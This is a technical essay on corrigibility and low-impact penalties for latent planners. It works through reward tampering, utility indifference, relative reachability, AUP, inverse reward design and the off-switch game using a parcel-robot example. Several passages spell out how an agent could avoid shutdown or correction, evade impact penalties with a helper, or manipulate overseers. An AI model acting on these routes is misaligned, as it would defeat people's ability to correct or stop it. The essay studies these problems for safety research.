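Suppose the parcel robot has nine errands left, and a technician is on the way to add a term that will make it switch from plan C to plan A. The planner scores the future with its present cost, under which plan C costs 0.14 per errand and plan A costs 0.20, so the nine errands cost 1.26 by plan C and 1.80 by plan A. If the planner predicts that the revision will change its later choices, preventing the revision saves 0.54, and a detour of up to 53 steps to avoid the technician is worthwhile. If it plans as though it will keep choosing plan C, it will not take any extra steps to avoid the technician, because it predicts a cost of 1.26 whether or not the technician comes.

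*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of agent that both judge the future by their current objective. The first takes into account that a changed objective would change its later actions, so it may have an incentive to preserve the current one. The second plans as if it will choose all its later actions by the current objective, so it has no incentive to influence changes to that objective.

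One example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial objective mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on a square that represents the user corrects the mistake, and two other squares let the agent alter its own objective. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives alters its objective to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor alters its objective, and ends up gathering diamonds.

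LeCun's planners probably start out closer to the agent that ignores revisions. When HWM and H-JEPA predict the result of a plan, they assume the robot will carry out the planned actions, even though a later change to the cost would make it choose others. Such a planner could therefore have a reason to prevent somebody from switching it off, because its planned actions would then have no effect, but no reason to prevent somebody from changing its cost. If the technician had to switch the robot off to install the new term, the planner would have a reason to avoid the installation too.

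LeCun's critic could change this, because it learns from what actually happened. If robots recorded higher costs after meeting a technician, the critic would learn to predict those costs, and the planner would avoid technicians. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar difference between learning methods. SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent takes, may naturally account for changes in the objective, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may naturally ignore them.

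A robot that ignores revisions will do nothing to prevent a technician from adding a guardrail, but it will also do nothing to prevent a vandal from deleting one. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let users change it. LeCun faces the same choice in deciding whether guardrails should be immutable or revisable.

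Their result also rests on assumptions that could fail for a household robot. One is that the objective affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people cooperated with the robot because they knew its guardrails, this assumption would fail, and the robot might gain by influencing those guardrails. Another is that the objective scores states of the world and not the agent's future objectives.

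Retraining the world model can have much the same effect as changing the cost, because the latent states that a fixed cost takes as input may come to represent something else. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees this may have an incentive to preserve its old model. A planner of LeCun's type that foresaw this effect might therefore resist retraining as well as new guardrails.

One alternative is an agent that is uncertain about its objective and learns about it from people. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence the information people provide is to make it more informative. The agent would visit a trustworthy user as soon as possible, but it might also interrogate people forcefully or ignore a correction that it wrongly judged uninformative. Soares and colleagues add that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers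 make a mistake in the learning rule. An agent whose rule was to maximise people's internal satisfaction would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

### Making a planner indifferent

Soares and colleagues say a corrigible system must let people change it or turn it off, and must not deceive them. It should also repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

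A shutdown button is a simple form of correction, but its designer must decide what the agent's objective should be once somebody has pressed it. If the objective scores shutdown too low, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button, and if it scores shutdown too high, the agent gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by misbehaving.

One proposal, *utility indifference*, adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same result either way. In terms of cost, let $C_N$ be the cost of the normal task and $C_S$ a cost that is low when the agent shuts down properly. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action $a$, the agent's cost is $C_S+f(a)$, where

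$$f(a)=\mathbb E[C_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb E[C_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

The two expected costs are then equal, so the agent gains nothing by paying to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

This works well on the parcel errand if we treat an interruption as a press of the button. The planner scores each plan as though nobody will interrupt it, so the costs are 0.10 for plan A, 0.12 for plan B and 0.13 for plan C. It picks plan A because that has the lowest cost, and the designers did not have to mention doors or storerooms.

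The method can also give the robot a reason to have its button pressed when the errand would fail. Suppose the parcel is missing half the time, which makes the errand fail. Plan A then costs 0.60. But the robot could spend 2 extra steps arranging for somebody to press its button whenever the parcel is missing. The parcel would then be there in every run without a press, so this plan would have an expected cost of only 0.12. Soares and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, where an agent builds a small arm that presses its own button if the coin lands the wrong way. An agent that can't reach the button might do something destructive so that people would press it.

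An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its button working. Soares and colleagues prove that it would not accept any extra cost to ensure that machines it builds or controls obey the button. If the parcel robot sent a second machine to do the errand, and making that machine respond to the button took one extra step, the planner would skip the step.

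## Penalties that need no list of forbidden subgoals

Designers can also penalize the effect that makes harmful plans useful. In the parcel errand, a penalty on any reduction in the chance of interruption led the planner back to plan A (going straight for the parcel), because plan B (locking the door) and plan C (a detour through the storeroom) beat it only by lowering that chance. The penalty of 1 per unit of probability exactly cancels the benefit of the lower risk and leaves only the cost of the extra steps, so it works equally well against ways of avoiding people that nobody has described. The penalty also doesn't reward plans that make interruption more likely, so the robot has no reason to get itself stopped when the parcel is missing, whereas under utility indifference it might.

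Like any soft penalty, this one can be outweighed, so it must be at least as large as the cost of failure. It also protects only interruption, which the designers had to specify, so it would not stop a plan that floods the storeroom. More general penalties penalize a plan for changing what can still happen afterwards.

### Counting the states that stay within reach

A ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking a vase in its path, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty instead, which can be large enough that the agent walks a few extra steps around the vase but small enough that it still makes the omelette.

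They measure how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ by

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of acting, $N_\pi$ is the number of steps it takes and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty, called *relative reachability*, is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

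$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\{R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\}.$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has brought about and $s'$ is a *baseline*, the state the designers compare it with.

Suppose a room holds ten vases, each whole or broken, and nothing else matters. This gives 1,024 states, all within reach while every vase is whole. With $\gamma=1$, breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline would be 1 in all three cases, so after one accident the agent would have no reason to spare the other vases. Relative reachability penalizes each further break, but by a shrinking amount, and the tenth vase adds only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value.

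The choice of baseline caused more trouble in the gridworld tests. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty counts the meal as a loss because eating the sushi can't be undone. The agent took the dish off the belt, so a penalty meant to make it harmless gave it a reason to stop the person from eating.

Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase continues to count as a difference from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

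The *stepwise* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both faults. But the baseline still depends on what counts as doing nothing. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so spilling it while driving would add no penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would have to find such a default for every task.

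Relative reachability counts only losses of reachability, which is a serious gap for convergent subgoals, because resources and freedom from interruption let an agent reach more states. In a test with an off switch, agents disabled the switch when the penalty compared them with inaction and counted only losses, but did not when it also counted gains.

### Keeping other goals equally attainable

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, counts gains and losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

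$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The agent subtracts this penalty from its task reward, and a planner would add it to its cost. The penalty is close to a change in POWER, except that a gain for one goal cannot offset a loss for another. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, puts it in the same family as relative reachability, which has an auxiliary goal for every state and counts only losses.

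The auxiliary goals can be random because some things help with nearly every goal, which is also why convergent subgoals are worrying. An agent that gains or loses one of these things changes its score on many goals at once, including goals nobody wrote down. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP can reproduce the penalty in the parcel errand without listing interruption as a forbidden subgoal. Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth $v$ if the robot stays on and nothing if somebody stops it, and even an idle robot faces the 10% risk of being stopped. Each goal is then worth $0.90v$ if the robot does nothing. Plan B raises this to $v$, a change of 11%, and plan C raises it to $0.99v$, a change of 10%. With $\lambda=1$, and ignoring effects that all three plans share, plan B rises from 0.12 to 0.23 and plan C from 0.14 to 0.24, while plan A stays at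 0.20.

But suppose people interrupt only a robot that is working. An idle robot then keeps the full $v$, and plan A lowers it to $0.90v$, so plan A costs 0.30. Plan B preserves the full $v$ and still costs 0.12. The penalty now makes locking the door more attractive than before. Comparing one step at a time does not help, because only working steps risk interruption.

*Conservative Agency* tests the design choices separately in five small gridworlds. Most of the agents were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model:

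| Agent | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP planner, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP planner, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP planner, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
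| Relative reachability planner, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions over only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. A planner that predicts several steps of inaction, including the shutdown, computes the larger figure. AUP therefore suits planners better than simpler agents, provided that the planners' models predict shutdown.

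### A larger test

We can learn little from small grids about how these penalties would work in a kitchen. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that such penalties needed further research before they could be applied to large, changing worlds, and they provided a world to test them in. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent earns reward for making or removing certain patterns. Its designers also want it to leave the green patterns alone, but its reward does not account for them.

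In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. An encoder compressed each picture of the world into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. They trained the encoder without singling out green cells.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
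|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

These results are good for a penalty that contains no information about what to protect, but they are uneven, and the agents were tested in the same environments they trained in. Side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more environments. Four or eight auxiliary goals also worked less well than one, contrary to the gridworld results. Raising the weight $\lambda$ to five times its usual final value made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

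Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must lower performance on the task. Turner and colleagues answer that this may be true of optimal behaviour, but that the penalty may happen to improve learned behaviour. Their answer helps little with a planner whose search already finds the plan with the lowest task cost, because an extra term can only leave that cost unchanged or raise it. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally carry a high "safety tax" of this kind.

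The weight $\lambda$ may not need to be chosen by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ according to how often actions turn out badly.

### Needed resources, reversible harms and helpers

A penalty on gaining abilities also penalizes tasks that require them. For example, the traveller with $500 has an expected cost of 0.30 from not affording the fare. Raising $100 has a cost of 0.02 and lowers the expected cost to 0.05. Suppose the traveller's ability to pursue other goals is proportional to the money in hand, so that raising $100 changes it by 20%. With $\lambda=1$, raising the $100 brings the total to 0.27, which is less than 0.30, so the traveller does it. Raising another $400 would add 0.80 in penalty and save at most 0.05, so the traveller stops there, as a designer would hope.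 With $\lambda=1.2$, raising the first $100 brings the total to 0.31, so the traveller doesn't raise it and sets out without enough money for the likely fares.

The gridworlds contain an extreme case of the same problem. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty equals $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward and the agent never reaches the goal.

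AUP also measures what the agent can do, not what people can do. If the parcel robot leaves somebody outside in the cold but could let them in at any time, its ability to pursue a goal such as "everyone is indoors" hardly changes, so the penalty is small even if the robot never opens the door. AUP protects best against harms that nobody can undo.

A planner could evade the measure by building a helper. Suppose building one takes 3 steps and the helper locks the door and fetches the parcel in another 12, for a cost of 0.15. Locking the door would ordinarily add a penalty because it frees the robot from interruption, but the helper can cancel this by switching the robot off one time in ten. The robot's prospects are then the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero and the plan beats plan A's 0.20. Designers could also penalise the helper's abilities, but the world model would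 have to identify which machines and programs are carrying out the robot's plan. The agent had nothing to build in the gridworlds, so those results do not test this.

### What these penalties would require of a latent planner

Planners like HWM and H-JEPA already take a picture as the goal and search for a way to reach it, so their auxiliary goals could be other pictures. To compute an AUP penalty, the planner would predict the latent state at the end of a plan and work out how close it could get to each picture from there. It would then do the same for a plan of standing still.

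This penalty would take a lot of computation. HWM considers 3,000 high-level plans in each of 15 rounds. With 30 auxiliary goals, the default number in the gridworld tests, it would need about 1.35 million further searches to choose one plan. A trained network could estimate the results of these searches instead, much as LeCun's critic estimates future discomfort, but it would have to do so for every auxiliary goal. Relative reachability would take even more computation because it compares all pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead.

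The SafeLife agents are a partial precedent for using such a penalty in a planner with learned latent states. Their auxiliary goal came from a learned latent summary, and a network estimated how attainable it was. But the agents were trained policies and did not search through predicted latent states. Their summary was also a single number, and longer summaries mostly led to more side effects, which is discouraging for planners whose latent states contain hundreds of numbers. HWM and H-JEPA have no such penalty in their costs.

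A latent planner would also need to predict what happens when it does nothing, including what people would do meanwhile. Recordings of robots at work may contain few examples of robots doing nothing. If the latent state leaves out the sushi, taking it away has no measured effect on any auxiliary goal.

### The cost of a human veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, examines a cost that designers don't have to write, because it follows from the agent's own goal. If people override the agent with probability $v$, and an override loses it $L$ on average, the expected loss is

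$$d=vL.$$

In the parcel errand, $v$ is 0.10, $L$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.10. An agent that could achieve $X^*$ without overrides expects $X^*-d$, so it does better as $v$ falls. This is true for any goal that takes time and that an override would set back.

The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from being corrected. With those assumptions in place the result is, as Clark acknowledges, nearly true by definition, and it says nothing about how large $d$ is. Whether to act on it depends on a second calculation. Suppose a response succeeds with probability $q$ and then removes $\Delta$ of the loss, has a cost of $c$, and provokes an override with probability $p$ that loses $d'$. Its net gain is

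$$q\Delta-c-p(d'-d).$$

For a lock that always works and provokes nobody, this is $0.10-0.02=0.08$, the saving that made plan B attractive. Clark applies the formula to making oneself indispensable, influencing overseers and removing them, but does not settle which of these gives the largest value.

The paper's less obvious result is that an agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to wipe out the people it serves, but may still gain by manipulating the few who can override it. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, total welfare would fall by only about 2.5 millionths, so the goal would deter only manipulation that gained less than that.

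This applies to goals that add up the welfare of all humanity, counting everyone equally, and only if the harm stays with the overseers. It fails if manipulation makes everyone worse off, or if the goal forbids manipulating anyone. In LeCun's guardrails, an empathy term that summed harm over many people could be far too weak to protect the person holding the switch, while a constraint against deceiving that person would not weaken as more people were counted. Giving more people the power to override would also help.

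Clark also tested whether AI systems can derive the basic argument. Eight leading language models received the premises, without the paper's vocabulary, and each answered up to ten times. Six usually concluded that the possibility of intervention lowers an agent's expected success whatever its goal, so the agent has a reason to reduce that possibility. In a pilot, three models had rejected the last step because the premises placed the override outside the agent's control. The test shows that the argument is easy to derive, but not what the models would do themselves, because they were reasoning about an abstract agent.

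A planner with an immutable cost fits the assumption of a settled goal well, but fits the assumption that correction has no benefit less well. Suppose half of the interruptions, or 5% of all errands, prevent a crash that would add 3 to the robot's cost. Locking the door now allows those crashes, so plan B has an expected cost of $0.12+0.15=0.27$. Plan A's is only 0.20, so the robot leaves the door unlocked even though its cost is fixed. This requires a world model that predicts the robot's own mistakes and a cost that already counts the harm. If people step in to prevent a harm that the cost omits, the planner still treats them only as an obstacle.

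### Treating the written cost as evidence

The planner can assign value to that second kind of intervention only if it allows that its cost might be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The written reward is good evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind.

They describe a reward by weights on features, such as the number of squares of grass a robot crosses. If the designer wrote weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training world $\tilde M$, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

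$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training world, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about the weights, and $Z(w)$ keeps the formula from favouring weights that would score every behaviour highly. If the training world has no lava, the lava feature is zero whatever the robot does there. The weight on lava then cancels out, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as before.

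A robot that is uncertain about the cost of lava may still cross it unless it also plans cautiously. Suppose a direct route takes 10 steps and crosses lava, while a detour takes 14. Each step costs 1, and crossing the lava might add $-10$, 0 or 10 to the cost with equal probability. A planner that minimizes the average cost takes the direct route, which costs 10 on average. A planner that minimizes the worst-case cost takes the detour, because the direct route could cost 20. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be this cautious, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole route, or comparing rewards with those of a reference point.

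Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland. A robot that took its reward literally drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. The method also worked in a harder version in which the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw measurements of the terrain. In another test, some squares matched the target on one sensor and grass on another, and the robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed.

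This comes close to a defence against harms nobody thought of, but as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it assumes that the written reward is right for the training world. If the parcel robot's designers tested it in a building with no lockable doors, the robot should avoid locking one as it would avoid lava. But if it dodged people during testing and nobody objected, it would treat dodging people as acceptable. Plan C might still escape notice, because it consists of ordinary steps through an ordinary room, and nothing about it is new unless some feature describes the chance of interruption.

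Caution also has a drawback. A robot that assumes the worst about lava may also assume the worst about a harmless new carpet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the robot could ask a person, but LeCun wants planners that can cope with unfamiliar situations.

In a latent planner, the features could be the squared differences between each number in the predicted state and its counterpart in the goal state, with an uncertain weight on each. This would need less computation than AUP, because the planner could predict each plan's outcome once and score it under many sets of weights. It would still need a record of the situations the designers considered, and an encoder that gives lava and grass different latent states. The Lavaland tests with raw measurements come closest to this, though they used a small grid and no learned world model.

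### Letting a person decide

The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose it gives its action a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth $-10$:

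| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting the person decide is best, because a person who knows what they want stops only the bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad.

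The advantage of deferring disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, acting at once earns 10, and deferring earns at most 10. If the person wrongly stops a good action one time in ten, deferring earns 9 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. A planner with a fixed and certain cost is in the same position because its cost defines what counts as good. A person's decision to stop it is a reason to expect failure but never evidence that the plan was bad.

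Human error also affects whether an uncertain robot should defer. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the example is worth $7-10e$. This is better than acting at once if $e$ is below 0.30, the probability that the robot's action is bad. If the robot became 95% sure of its action, it would defer only to a person who was wrong less than 5% of the time, so an overconfident robot would stop deferring too soon. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the model as a game in which one player's move conveys information to the other, also notes that too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to defer to an irrational person. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give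 the child an off switch.

The robot must also correctly understand why people stop it. Clark cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction. Clark also notes that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable its switch, find that out and only then decide what to do.

To reproduce the result, a planner would need both several possible costs and a prediction that people are more likely to stop a plan when it is bad by their standards. If it expects to learn nothing more about which cost is right, it behaves exactly as if it had their average. The parcel robot predicts an interruption with probability 0.10 whatever it is doing. In the example above, a robot with that model would value deferring at $0.90\times4=3.6$, less than the 4 it gets from acting at once.

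A latent planner would therefore need a set of candidate costs, a world model that predicts how people react under each one, and a rule for revising its beliefs about the cost when someone intervenes. Designers could fix that rule and leave the cost open to revision. HWM and H-JEPA each have one goal image and one measure of distance to it, so stopping them cannot change how they score the next plan.
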